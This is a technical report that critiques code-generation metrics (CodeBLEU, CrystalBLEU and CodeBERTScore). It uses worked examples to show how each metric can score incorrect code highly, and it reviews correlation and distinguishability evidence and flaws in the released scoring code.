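| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| BLEU_weight alone | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.985 |
| Match_ast alone | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Match_df alone | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
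| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |

CodeBLEU has a higher correlation than BLEU in all three columns, and Ren and colleagues call the improvements significant. But each correlation is computed from only three or four systems. With three systems, two unrelated sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.979 or more about one time in fifteen.

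The BLEU correlation for bug repair also seems to be wrong. Recomputing it from the printed system averages gives 0.982 instead of 0.923, while the other eight correlations for BLEU, exact match and equal-weight CodeBLEU come out within 0.002 of the printed values. Either an average or the printed correlation contains an error. If the averages are right, BLEU correlates slightly better with the judges' scores than CodeBLEU does on this task, and the largest of CodeBLEU's three improvements over BLEU disappears.

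The individual terms' correlations with human ratings give little support for combining all four. Subtree match alone correlates better than equal-weight CodeBLEU on text-to-code and translation, and data-flow match alone does so on all three tasks. Keyword weighting lowers the correlation on two tasks, compared with plain BLEU. Exact match, which Ren and colleagues reject as too strict, has the best correlation on bug repair, at 0.999. They attribute this to small bugs usually having a single fix, which the judges had in mind when they rated the outputs. This is reasonable, but it means that the choice of metric depends on how many correct answers a task allows.

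Ren and colleagues chose the recommended weights using the same data. They tried seven settings, from (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), and picked the one with the highest correlations. It improved on equal weights by 0.001 to 0.005, and they had no separate data to check it on. The setting (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4) did better on bug repair (0.984). With eleven systems in total, differences this small are not evidence for one setting over another.

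The CodeBLEU paper also tests whether differences in the metric are stable. It splits the 500 outputs into 20 blocks of 25 and compares each system with the one ranked just below it. The paired t-statistics ranged from 2.1 to 38, all above the 1.7 needed for significance at the 95% level. CodeBLEU therefore separates the systems consistently, but this doesn't show that it measures code quality.

### Errors that leave trees and data flow unchanged

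The mean-of-an-array example favours CodeBLEU because the mistake is in which variable the method returns. In the sum/len example, the mistake is an operator. The subtree term ignores operators because they are leaves of the syntax tree, and the data-flow term ignores them because they aren't variables. The wrong candidate `return sum(x) * len(x)` therefore gets full marks on both terms, which make up half of the total score with equal weights and four fifths with the recommended ones.

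| | `return sum(x) * len(x)` (wrong) | `return statistics.mean(x)` (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |
| BLEU_weight | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Match_ast | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Match_df | 1.00 | 0 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The right answer shares only one of the reference's seven subtrees (the whole program, the return statement, the division, two calls and two argument lists), and that one is an argument list. The reference uses `x` twice, which makes a link between the two uses, while the right answer uses it once and has no links. Scoring whole functions, with the header `def average(x):` in front of each version, helps a little, but with equal weights the right answer still scores about 0.50 and the wrong one about 0.94.

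The new terms thus raise the score of the wrong answer far above its BLEU of 0.66, and the recommended weights raise it further. Several other common mistakes have the same effect:

- Calling the wrong function. `return max(x) / len(x)` has the same tree and the same data flow as the reference, and scores 0.93 with equal weights or 0.97 with the recommended ones.
- Swapping the operands. In a function `def sub(a, b):`, the line `return b - a` in place of `return a - b` has the same tokens, subtrees and data-flow edges, since the comparison ignores positions. It scores 0.94 or 0.98, and its answer has the wrong sign.
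- Changing a comparison. `<` and `<=` are the same kind of node, and so are `==` and `!=`. The palindrome mutant that Dristi and Dwyer describe would lose nothing in either structural term.
- Changing a constant, as long as its type stays the same.

Programmers and models both make these errors. The data-flow term records only which variables feed into which, so it cannot distinguish programs that do different things with the same inputs, although Ren and colleagues describe it as a measure of "logic correctness".

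### The released code

Microsoft's published scoring code confirms the two perfect scores. For each subtree, it prints the node types without their text, then looks for the same printout in the candidate. The paper removes leaves completely, but the code keeps their types, so it can tell an integer constant from a decimal one but not from another integer.

The total for the wrong candidate is lower than the paper's formula implies because the code computes the keyword term differently. In *remove duplicates*, Wang (2021) deleted a copy of the same files, including the keyword scorer, from the repository of CodeT5, a code model from Salesforce. The scorer uses runs of one to four tokens, as BLEU does, but applies the keyword weights (1 for keywords, 0.2 for the rest) only to single tokens. It also divides by the reference's counts instead of the candidate's. For the wrong candidate, the four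 fractions are 13/14, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and their geometric mean is 0.66, the same as BLEU to two decimals. Its CodeBLEU score is 0.83 with equal weights and 0.93 with the recommended ones. The right candidate scores 0.12 with equal weights and 0.13 with the recommended ones.

The released code in effect counts BLEU twice, with a slight adjustment for keywords. The code is probably closer than the formula to what was run for the paper, but the paper says explicitly that it considers keywords only for single tokens.

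Repeated structures also get more credit than the paper's formula allows. The formula clips the count, so each subtree in the candidate can match only one in the reference. The released subtree matcher only checks whether each reference subtree occurs somewhere in the candidate. Suppose the reference has three lines, `a = f(x)`, `b = g(y)` and `c = h(z)`, and the candidate has only the first. The reference has 13 subtrees, four for each line and one for the whole program. With clipping, the candidate matches 4 of 13, or 0.31. The released code counts 12 of 13, or 0.92, although two thirds of the program is missing. The brevity penalty lowers the two n-gram terms. The data-flow code is stricter and removes each edge once it has matched.

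Before parsing, the CodeBLEU code removes comments using Java's rules, whatever the language. In Python, it therefore treats the integer division operator `//` as the start of a comment and leaves real comments, which begin with `#`, in place. Microsoft's top-level script expects each program on a single line, so the syntax and data-flow terms ignore everything after a Python program's first `//`.

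Adding references to cover solutions that look different can lower a CodeBLEU score. BLEU credits an n-gram that occurs in any reference, but the syntax and data-flow terms sum matches and totals over all references instead of using the best one. Suppose a task has two references, `return sum(x) / len(x)` and `return statistics.mean(x)`, and the candidate is a copy of the second. It matches all five subtrees of the second reference and two of the seven in the first, so its subtree score is 7/12, or 0.58.

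### Code that doesn't parse, and code without data flow

Ren and colleagues expect the subtree term to catch grammatical errors, since a missing token changes the tree. Such errors do lower the score, but not always by much. As with TSED, broken code still gets a tree, and its undamaged subtrees match, which is why the Java method without its final brace still matched 13 of 21 subtrees. If data-flow extraction raises an error, Microsoft's released code catches it and continues with an empty data flow, so the candidate gets 0 on the data-flow term.

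References can lack data flow too. `return os.getcwd()` has no variable whose value comes from another, so there is nothing to match. The released code then prints a warning to ignore the data-flow score but still adds it to the sum as a zero. An exact copy of this reference gets 0.75 with equal weights and 0.60 with the recommended ones, which give data flow a higher weight.

Very short code also scores lower because it contains no runs of three or four tokens. The released BLEU and the keyword scorer both replace the missing counts with 0.1, so an exact copy of `return 0` gets 0.32 on each n-gram term and 0.41 overall with equal weights.

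These penalties mostly disappear when the script scores a whole test set in one run, because it adds up matches and totals over all programs before dividing, and a reference with no data flow adds nothing to either. Evaluators who score each snippet separately and average the results include all the zeros. The two procedures also give different results for BLEU. In an example from the documentation of the released BLEU code, two sentences score 0.592 when their counts are pooled and 0.622 when their separate scores are averaged. Readers can't tell which procedure was used if a paper reports only "CodeBLEU".

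### One name, several scores

Many evaluators don't run Microsoft's scripts directly. An unofficial Python package, codebleu, builds on them and supports thirteen languages, up from the original's seven. An example in its documentation compares the candidate `def add ( a , b ) : return a + b` with the reference `def sum ( first , second ) : return second + first`. This pair scored 0.5537 in 2024 and scores 0.7135 in version 0.8.0, from November 2026.

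The whole difference comes from the keyword term, which rose from 0.11 to 0.75. The new value follows the paper's definition. The candidate has twelve tokens, two of which are the keywords `def` and `return`, so the total weight is 20. The two keywords and five other tokens match, which gives 15/20. The old value comes from the four-fraction version in Microsoft's code. The update brings the package into line with the paper, but its new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The example also shows that the data-flow term ignores the order of operands, since `a + b` scores 1.0 against `second + first`, which is correct for addition.

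The package's maintainers also warn that a new version of a tree-sitter grammar can change the shape of the parse trees and therefore the scores, so they advise recording the versions of CodeBLEU, tree-sitter and the grammar with every result. They describe the data-flow extractors as approximations that don't implement a compiler's full rules. For example, TypeScript code goes through the JavaScript extractor.

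Spacing has a larger effect than any of these. Both the original script and the package split code at spaces by default, which works only if every symbol already has spaces around it. Without those spaces, Microsoft's version of CodeBLEU with equal weights gives the wrong sum/len candidate 0.60 instead of 0.83.

| How the wrong candidate is scored | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|
| Paper's formula, recommended weights | 0.96 |
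| Microsoft's code, recommended weights | 0.93 |
| Paper's formula, equal weights | 0.90 |
| Microsoft's code, equal weights | 0.83 |
| Microsoft's code, equal weights, no spaces around symbols | 0.60 |

The script weights the components equally by default, but the paper recommends different weights, so users who keep the default compute a different metric from those who follow the paper. In published tables, such as the one for bug repair above, models' scores often differ by two or three points. These differences can be meaningful only if all the scores come from the same scoring code, weights, parser version and tokeniser.

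## CrystalBLEU: ignoring the n-grams that all programs share

CodeBLEU gives a keyword such as `return` or `int` five times the weight of any other token, whereas CrystalBLEU gives the most common keywords no weight. Eghbali and Pradel (2022), who introduced the metric in *CrystalBLEU*, observe that unrelated programs share many n-grams because a language's syntax and its programmers' conventions repeat the same sequences. Almost any two Java files contain `) ;` and `public static`, so matching these n-grams is little evidence that a candidate resembles its reference.

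*BLEU it All Away!* (Applis, 2022) cites Eghbali and Pradel's finding that random samples of English literature have a BLEU of about 20 out of 100 with each other, while random samples of Java have about 40. A model that scores 45 on Java may therefore be only slightly better than chance. The paper also notes that the code model CodeBERT scored 17.65 when generating documentation, which is below the English baseline. The comparison is loose because documentation is not literature and BLEU depends on the tokeniser, but it shows why a BLEU score means little without a baseline.

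### The ignored list

To compute CrystalBLEU, an evaluator takes a corpus of code in the relevant language, counts all its n-grams of length 1 to 4, and lists the k most frequent. These are the *trivially shared n-grams*. The metric is BLEU with the listed n-grams left out of both the matches and the totals:

pₙ = (matching n-grams not on the list) / (all the candidate's n-grams not on the list)

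The usage example in the *CrystalBLEU* repository sets k to 500. CrystalBLEU doesn't use a parser, so it works on any language and on incomplete code. The evaluator builds the list once per corpus, and after that scoring should take about as much compute as BLEU.

A short n-gram occurs at least as often as any longer one that contains it, so the list favours short n-grams. A 4-gram contains up to nine shorter n-grams (four single tokens, three pairs and two triples). Apart from ties at the cut-off, it can be on the list only if all of them are too.

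Take a reference that adds up an array and a candidate that prints numbers:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += a[i];
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) print(i);
```

The loop header has 14 tokens, the reference 21 and the candidate 19. Suppose the ignored list consists of the header's 46 n-grams.

| | BLEU | CrystalBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 16/19 | 0/1 |
| p₂ | 13/18 | 0/5 |
| p₃ | 12/17 | 0/5 |
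| p₄ | 11/16 | 0/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.66 | 0 |

BLEU gives the printing loop 0.66 because of the header, the same score it gave `return sum(x) * len(x)`, which has one wrong operator. CrystalBLEU gives the loop 0. The only single token left in it is `print`, since `(`, `i`, `)` and `;` all occur in the header.

The score of 0 depends on the list containing all of the header's n-grams. Other loops use `length` or `size` instead of `n`, so n-grams containing `n` might not be on the list. If the list omits the ten header n-grams that contain `n`, the precisions become 1/2, 2/7, 3/8 and 4/9, and the score rises from 0 to 0.35.

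### Choosing the corpus and k

*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that CrystalBLEU's inventors recommend setting k to 500, though anything from 100 to 1,000 works for Java and C++. There is less guidance on the corpus. *CodeEditor* (Li et al., 2022), a study of models that edit existing code, took the ignored n-grams from the training set of each dataset it tested on. This is convenient and adapts the list to the kind of code in the test. But the list then changes from one dataset to the next, so CrystalBLEU scores on different datasets are not directly comparable.

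A corpus can also be too small to distinguish a language's common patterns from the content of its programs. Bauerfeind and colleagues used CrystalBLEU on Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes to a driving simulator, with a dataset of 146 scripts. One example script contains the line `param weather = 'ClearNoon'`. If an evaluator built the list of n-grams to ignore from a corpus this small and most scripts set the same weather, that line could easily be among the 500 most common n-grams. CrystalBLEU would then give a candidate no credit for setting the weather correctly.

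Someone who follows the *CrystalBLEU* package page, for version 0.1, may also ignore no n-grams at all and report plain BLEU under the name CrystalBLEU. The repository's example collects n-grams of all four lengths, but the one on the package page counts only the items of the tokenised corpus. If those items are single tokens, the list contains no pairs, triples or 4-grams. Even the single tokens may not be ignored, because the repository's example stores every n-gram as a Python tuple, even when it is one token long, whereas a bare token is a string, and Python never treats a tuple and a string as equal.

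Short snippets are a problem whichever n-grams are on the ignored list. `return i;` has three tokens, two pairs and one triple, and a Java list could include all six. An exact copy of that line would then have no n-grams left to match, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Longer snippets often have a few n-grams left, but they score zero if none match at one of the four lengths, as in BLEU. Dristi and Dwyer found that many of CrystalBLEU's scores were zero. The package's scoring function pools the counts over a whole test set, as Microsoft's CodeBLEU script does, so the zeros appear only when an evaluator scores snippets one at a time.

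### Renamed variables and wrong operators

After CrystalBLEU removes the shared n-grams, its score depends on the less common ones, many of which contain names. It therefore gives a lower score than BLEU to a correct candidate that uses different names. The table below uses the same reference loop and 46-item list as the example above and changes only the candidate's body.

| Candidate body | Behaviour | BLEU | CrystalBLEU |
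|---|---|---|---|
| `print(i);` | unrelated | 0.66 | 0 |
| `sum += arr[i];` | correct, with both variables renamed throughout | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| `total -= a[i];` | wrong sign | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The filter lowers the unrelated loop's score, as intended, but it makes the comparison between the other two loops worse. BLEU already scores the wrong loop above the correct one, 0.87 to 0.77, and CrystalBLEU scores the wrong loop almost twice as high as the correct one.

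CrystalBLEU's filter can remove part of the evidence of an error when the error is a common token, such as an operator. If `-=` is on the list of ignored n-grams, it no longer counts against the wrong loop as a single-token mismatch, and the loop's score rises from 0.61 to 0.65. Applis gives a similar pair, `return (a + b) == (b - a)` and `return (a - b) == (b + a)`, whose single tokens all match although the expressions differ. He calls the pair's BLEU score near perfect, but it is about 0.50 with the usual four n-gram lengths.

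Shuffling the blocks of a translation, the trick that Tran and colleagues used against BLEU, would cost CrystalBLEU no matches either.

Zhou and colleagues give an example that combines these faults. The reference is a Java method that returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate loops over the list in the same way but returns true or false instead of the position. Another correctly returns the position but loops with an index. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score the true-or-false version higher because its loop and `equals` test match the reference word for word, while the correct version writes its loop differently. Changing k is unlikely to fix this, because the shared text is specific to the task. Applis describes fixes to BLEU of this kind as mostly "ductaping the underlying problems", a harsh description but a fair one when the goal is to measure correctness.

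### Distinguishability

Eghbali and Pradel evaluated CrystalBLEU mainly on its ability to separate similar programs from unrelated ones. Their measure, *distinguishability*, is

d = (average score of pairs that do the same thing) / (average score of pairs that do not)

A metric that cannot tell the two groups apart has d = 1, and a higher d is better. In the original definition, programs are grouped into classes that do the same thing. Each program is scored once against all the others in its class and once against all the programs in another class, using them as references. Zhou and colleagues, and Dristi and Dwyer, use a simpler version that compares programs two at a time.

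The paper's headline result is that CrystalBLEU distinguishes similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and CodeBLEU. The repository has scripts for three code datasets. *Concode* contains Java methods with their documentation, and *BigCloneBench* contains pairs of Java methods labelled as clones or non-clones. The third comes from *ShareCode*, an online programming contest site, and counts solutions to the same problem as equivalent if they all pass the site's tests. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, this dataset has 6,958 programs for 278 problems in Java and C++. They used it to compare CrystalBLEU with their own metric, CodeBERTScore:

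| Distinguishability on ShareCode | CodeBERTScore | CrystalBLEU | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java programs | 9.56 | 5.96 | 2.36 | 1.44 |
| C++ programs | 9.13 | 6.94 | 2.51 | 1.42 |

CrystalBLEU's d is about 2.5 times BLEU's in Java and 2.8 times in C++, and 4.1 and 4.9 times CodeBLEU's. These ratios are roughly in line with the paper's range. CodeBLEU has the lowest d of the four metrics. Its value of 1.44 in Java means that an unrelated program gets on average 69% of the score of an equivalent one. This fits CodeBLEU's design, since it gives extra credit for keywords and syntax, which unrelated programs also share.

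### Raising the score to a power

Although CodeBERTScore came first in this table, Zhou and colleagues argue that distinguishability is not a reliable way to compare metrics. They raised every CodeBERTScore to a power k (unrelated to the k of the ignored list) and measured distinguishability again. It grew almost exponentially with k and reached 120,000. The metric had not improved, because raising scores between 0 and 1 to a power keeps them in the same order.

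If all similar pairs score 0.6 and all unrelated pairs score 0.3, distinguishability (d) is 2. Squaring the scores gives 0.36 and 0.09, so d = 4, and raising them to the tenth power gives d = 1,024. If BLEU's scores were equal within each group, squaring them would raise its distinguishability from 2.36 to 5.57 in Java and from 2.51 to 6.30 in C++. These values are close to CrystalBLEU's 5.96 and 6.94, though squaring ignores no n-grams. Real scores vary within each group, so the true figures would differ, but a gain of this size does not require a better metric.

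CodeBERTScore's own 9.56 is probably largely due to a similar transformation. Random unrelated Java programs have an average raw score of 0.78, and no score exceeds 1. If unrelated ShareCode pairs have the same average, the raw distinguishability cannot be higher than 1/0.78, or 1.28. Zhou and colleagues describe an optional rescaling that subtracts this baseline b and divides by 1 − b. They call it cosmetic because it doesn't change the ranking, but it can greatly increase distinguishability. For example, raw averages of 0.97 and 0.80 have a ratio of 1.21, and rescaling turns them into 0.86 and 0.09, which have a ratio of 9.5. Subtracting the average score of unrelated pairs brings the denominator close to zero, so the ratio can become almost arbitrarily large.

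Unlike raising scores to a power or rescaling them, CrystalBLEU's filter changes the order of candidates, so some of its gain may be real, but distinguishability can't measure how much. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing metrics by how they rank examples. A simple version would be the share of cases in which a similar pair scores higher than an unrelated one, which doesn't change when scores are raised to a power.

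The evidence on rankings is much less impressive than a factor of 2.5. An earlier *CrystalBLEU* short paper (2022) lists "high correlation with human judgement" in its abstract among the properties of BLEU that the metric keeps. That is generous to BLEU, since Tran and colleagues had measured a correlation of 0.583. On programmers' ratings of short Python snippets, Zhou and colleagues found a small improvement, with a Kendall's τ of 0.411 for CrystalBLEU and 0.374 for BLEU, but on test results in C++ and JavaScript CrystalBLEU did worse than BLEU.

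### Mislabelled pairs in BigCloneBench

Distinguishability also depends on correct labels, and one of the three datasets, BigCloneBench, has a serious problem with them. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) examined 406 pairs that BigCloneBench labels as clones although their texts differ greatly, and found that 93% did not have similar functionality. Pairs with such different texts make up 95% of the labeled clones in the dataset.

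The errors come from how the dataset's creators built it. They chose 43 tasks, such as copying a file, and searched a large collection of Java code for methods that might perform them. Judges then decided whether each method did the task, and 88% of the methods had just one judge. A method counted even if the task was only a small part of it. The creators labelled every two accepted methods for the same task as clones, and nobody checked the pairs. Two methods that each copy a file on the way to doing something else are therefore labelled as clones. One accepted "Copy File" method uploads a file to a server, and the dataset also lists it under "Connect to FTP Server". For "Copy File", 6 example methods and 3,084 accepted ones produced 4,772,505 clone pairs, more than half of the dataset's 8.9 million.

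Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and judged the results of 139 to be at risk. They still consider the dataset valid for its original purpose, testing whether tools find copies with similar text.

The bad labels in BigCloneBench probably do limited damage to the case for CrystalBLEU. Suppose a share m of the pairs labeled equivalent are really unrelated and score like unrelated pairs. A true distinguishability of d is then measured as (1 − m)d + m. With m = 0.93, a true value of 6 would be measured as 1.35, and a true value of 2.4 as 1.10. Such labels shrink the gap between two metrics, so they are unlikely to have created CrystalBLEU's advantage. They do make the BigCloneBench figures hard to interpret, since a metric should score most of these "clones" low. Eghbali and Pradel took their copy from CodeXGLUE, Microsoft's collection of code benchmarks,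 where the share of bad labels may be different. This criticism doesn't apply to the ShareCode labels, which are based on tests.

### Unrelated programs are easy to tell apart

Even with perfect labels, the ShareCode test is easier than scoring generated code. Its unrelated pairs are solutions to different contest problems, which usually differ in their names, constants and overall structure. When a metric scores generated code, the candidate and the reference address the same task, and the metric has to separate correct candidates from wrong ones that typically look a lot like the reference. Distinguishing solutions to different problems is closer to what a plagiarism checker needs, and Ebrahim and Joy have tested CrystalBLEU for that purpose.

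Dristi and Dwyer measured distinguishability on harder code, where similar-looking programs behave differently and different-looking programs behave the same. All four metrics they tested did worse, and CrystalBLEU's distinguishability fell the most, by 95.3%. Unless it started above 21, that puts it below 1, meaning that pairs with different behaviour scored higher on average than equivalent ones. The loops above suggest why CrystalBLEU fell the most. The correct loop's score is 0.89 times the wrong one's under BLEU but only 0.52 times under CrystalBLEU, which ignores the boilerplate that both loops share with the reference and that kept their BLEU scores close.

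## CodeBERTScore: matching tokens by learned vectors

CrystalBLEU, like BLEU, counts only exact matches, so a correct loop loses much of its score when its variables have different names from those in the reference. CodeBERTScore instead measures how similar tokens are by comparing the embeddings a trained model gives them. `arr` can then match `a` because the two variables serve the same purpose.

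### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) introduced the method to score translations and image captions, using Google's language model BERT. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which means the same as the reference but shares only one word with it.

BERTScore measures the similarity of two tokens as the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

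sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each token then takes its best match in the other text, and the metric averages the best matches in both directions:

P (precision) = average, over the candidate's tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

R (recall) = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest similarity to any candidate token

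F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore doesn't match n-grams, so word order affects the score only through the vectors, which change with context. Zhang and colleagues tested this on sentence pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words. A true paraphrase outscored a false one 69% of the time with BERTScore and 53% with BLEU, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors therefore hold some information about order, but BERTScore still gets nearly a third of these comparisons wrong.

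### The steps for code

Zhou and colleagues kept the matching and changed what goes into it. CodeBERTScore works in five steps:

1. Put the natural-language instruction in front of the reference, and the same instruction in front of the candidate.
2. Run each of the two texts through a CodeBERT model, which gives one vector per token.
3. Discard the vectors of the instruction, and those of brackets, dots, commas and other symbols. Arithmetic operators stay.
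4. Compute the cosine similarity of every remaining reference token with every remaining candidate token.
5. Take each token's best match and average into precision, recall, F1 and F3.

CodeBERT is a BERT-type model that Microsoft researchers trained on code and natural language in 2020. Zhou and colleagues trained it further to predict hidden tokens in code files, producing separate models for Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript. Each model trained for a million steps of 32 examples on code from a collection of 115 million GitHub files, which was less than one full pass through the files in its language.

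F3 is a version of F1 that favours recall:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, since 1/F3 = 0.1/P + 0.9/R, although people usually describe it as counting recall three times as much. *OpenClassGen* uses F3 to score generated Python classes, on the grounds that covering everything in the reference matters more than avoiding extra tokens. That is reasonable when a class is missing a method, but less convincing when a candidate does everything the reference does and also deletes a file.

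Suppose the reference is `sum(x)` and the candidate is `sum(x, 0)`, which gives the same result because 0 is only the starting value. After step 3 the reference has two tokens and the candidate has three. With invented similarities, the matrix might look like this:

| | `sum` | `x` | `0` | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference `sum` | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reference `x` | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
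| Best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |

Recall is the average of the last column, (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Precision is the average of the last row, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.77. F1 is then 0.81 and F3 is 0.84. The extra `0` has no counterpart in the reference, and its highest similarity is 0.6, with `x`. This lowers precision but hardly changes F3. The two `sum` tokens score 0.9 instead of 1 because their contexts differ.

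### A scale that starts near 0.8

Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but real scores lie in a narrow band near the top. The baseline b, the average score for random unrelated programs, is 0.78 in Java, and Zhou and colleagues found 0.76 in C++. A raw score of 0.89 is therefore only halfway between unrelated and identical Java code. The optional rescaling converts it to (0.89 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.5, and converts a raw 0.88 to 0.45. A one-point difference between two systems on the raw scale thus becomes about five points after rescaling, so scores are hard to interpret when a paper doesn't state which scale it used.

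Zhang and colleagues estimated b for English and other languages from a million random sentence pairs per language. They suspect that the narrow band comes from the geometry of the learned vectors. The matching rule probably adds to it, because only each token's highest similarity counts. A longer program has more tokens to match against, so two long unrelated programs should score higher than two short unrelated ones. A single b for a whole language doesn't correct for this effect of length.

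Rescaling keeps the order of candidates within one language, but it can change comparisons between languages. A raw score of 0.89 rescales to 0.50 in Java but 0.54 in C++, so a Java system with a slightly higher raw score can rank below a C++ one.

Rescaling also can't correct raw scores that rank pairs in the wrong order. Dristi and Dwyer measured average raw scores for three groups of Python program pairs. Unrelated programs scored 0.71, equivalent programs scored 0.89, and programs paired with a slightly altered copy that never gave the same output scored 0.99. Rescaling with 0.71 as the baseline gives the equivalent pairs 0.62 and the pairs with altered copies 0.97.

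### The index search

In the Java index search from the previous section, BLEU and CrystalBLEU give the candidate that returns true or false a higher score than the correct one. Zhou and colleagues report that CodeBERTScore scores the correct one higher.

The example is a good argument against BLEU, but it gives little evidence about learned vectors, because a much simpler method also gets it right. That method counts only names, keywords and numbers, ignores their order, and lets each match at most as often as it occurs in the reference, which has 21 such tokens.

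| Candidate | Words | Shared with reference | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns true or false (wrong) | 17 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Loops with an index (right) | 27 | 21 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The correct candidate contains every word of the reference, while the wrong one lacks `int`, `i`, `0` and `1`. Using recall and dropping the symbols is enough to rank them correctly.

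The vectors matter more when the names differ, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If the correct candidate used `pos` for `i` and `item` for `elem`, it would share only 16 words with the reference, and its F1 would fall to 0.67, below the wrong candidate's 0.74. A metric that matches `pos` with `i` by their role could still rank the correct candidate higher.

### The square root and the deleted folder

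The second example compares `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`. Both compute a square root, at least for non-negative numbers, but the only token they share is `x`. The tokeniser splits `sqrt` into `sq` and `rt`, and `0.5` into `0`, a full stop and `5`. A heatmap in the paper shows `sq` and `rt` matching `0` and `5`. Zhou and colleagues explain this match by noting that a square root is the power 0.5.

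A simpler possible explanation is that the best-match rule pairs every token with something, and even unrelated programs have high similarities. `sq` has to match `x`, `**`, `0` or `5`, whatever the model has learned about roots. Scoring `x ** 2` against the same reference would be a more informative test, because the score should drop clearly if the model represents what the exponent does. The published comparison doesn't include this control.

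A third example pairs `shutil.rmtree(folder)` with `os.rmdir(folder)` as two ways to delete a folder. CodeBERTScore aligns them token by token and ranks `os.rmdir(f)` above the bare expression `(folder)`, which does nothing. chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, ranks `(folder)` higher. CodeBERTScore's order is more sensible, but a high similarity here is partly a mistake, because `os.rmdir` deletes only an empty folder and raises an error otherwise, while `shutil.rmtree` deletes the folder with everything in it.

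The appendix has two longer cases, from Java and C++. The Java task is to count how often a substring occurs, including overlaps. The wrong candidate jumps ahead by the length of the substring after each match, so it finds "aa" in "aaaa" twice instead of three times. METEOR, a translation metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, scores it above a correct candidate, but CodeBERTScore does not. Zhou and colleagues chose these cases because CodeBERTScore was right and the best competing metric was wrong, so the cases don't show how often CodeBERTScore does better.

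### Design tests

Including the instruction raised Kendall's τ from 0.50 to 0.52. The instruction's vectors are excluded from the comparison, so the gain must come from the instruction's effect on the code's vectors. The 0.52 matches the result on programmers' ratings of Python snippets, where the standard deviation over three runs was 0.024, larger than the gain. The correlations with and without the instruction may vary together from run to run, which would make the difference more reliable than it looks, but the paper reports no paired test.

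The choice of layer seems to matter more. A CodeBERT model has twelve layers, and each computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below. The score's agreement with test results generally rises with depth, peaks before the last layer and then falls. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layers specialise in the training task, which is guessing hidden tokens. They used layer 7 for Java and for the ratings of Python snippets, layer 9 for Python test results, layer 10 for C++ and layer 11 for JavaScript. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern in translation, where the best layer was the 9th of 12 in the basic BERT and the 17th of 24 in a larger model.

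Zhou and colleagues chose the layer, and whether to use F1 or F3, by how well the scores agreed with ratings or tests, using cross-validation to keep the selection and test data separate. Someone who has neither ratings nor tests, which is the usual reason to use a similarity score, cannot do this and has to borrow a setting from another dataset.

The language-specific models did better than plain CodeBERT in most comparisons with test results, but plain CodeBERT came close. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for languages without their own model, such as Rust.

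Users of the released package may not get the metric described in the paper. The basic call in the package's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *code-bert-score* page, passes only the candidates, the references and the language, so the score ignores the instruction unless the user passes it separately. The documentation also advises using a layer between 5 and 10, which excludes layer 11, the one the paper used for JavaScript.

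### Similar contexts, different behaviour

The model is trained to predict hidden tokens, such as the gap in `for item in ___:`, so tokens that fit the same gaps get similar vectors. This is useful for `pos` and `i`. But `min` and `max` also fit the same gaps, as do `True` and `False`, or `+` and `-`. Training never runs the code, so the model gets no direct signal that swapping `min` for `max`, for example, reverses the result.

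BERTScore has the same weakness with factual errors. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by human judgement and by BERTScore. One translation had "Tuesday" where the reference had "Monday". People ranked it 413th and BERTScore ranked it 135th. Another had "English" instead of "German" and was ranked 558th and 131st respectively. Days of the week occur in the same kinds of sentences, as do names of languages, so their vectors are similar.

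Averaging makes this worse. Suppose a function has 50 tokens after punctuation is removed, and a candidate has `-` where the reference has `+`. If those two operators have a similarity of 0.8 and all other tokens match perfectly, the candidate scores 0.996. A correct candidate with different variable names, where 20 of the 50 tokens match at only 0.95, scores lower, at 0.98. These similarities are guesses, but if the others stayed the same, the correct candidate would score higher only if the two operators had a similarity below 0.

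The running example from the start of the report behaves the same way. After step 3, `return sum(x) / len(x)` has six tokens, and `return sum(x) * len(x)` differs in one. If the two operators have a similarity of 0.8, the incorrect version's recall is 0.97. The correct `return statistics.mean(x)` is unlikely to have a higher recall. Even if `return` and both uses of `x` matched perfectly, the similarities of `sum`, `/` and `len` to their best matches among its four tokens would have to total more than 2.8 out of 3.

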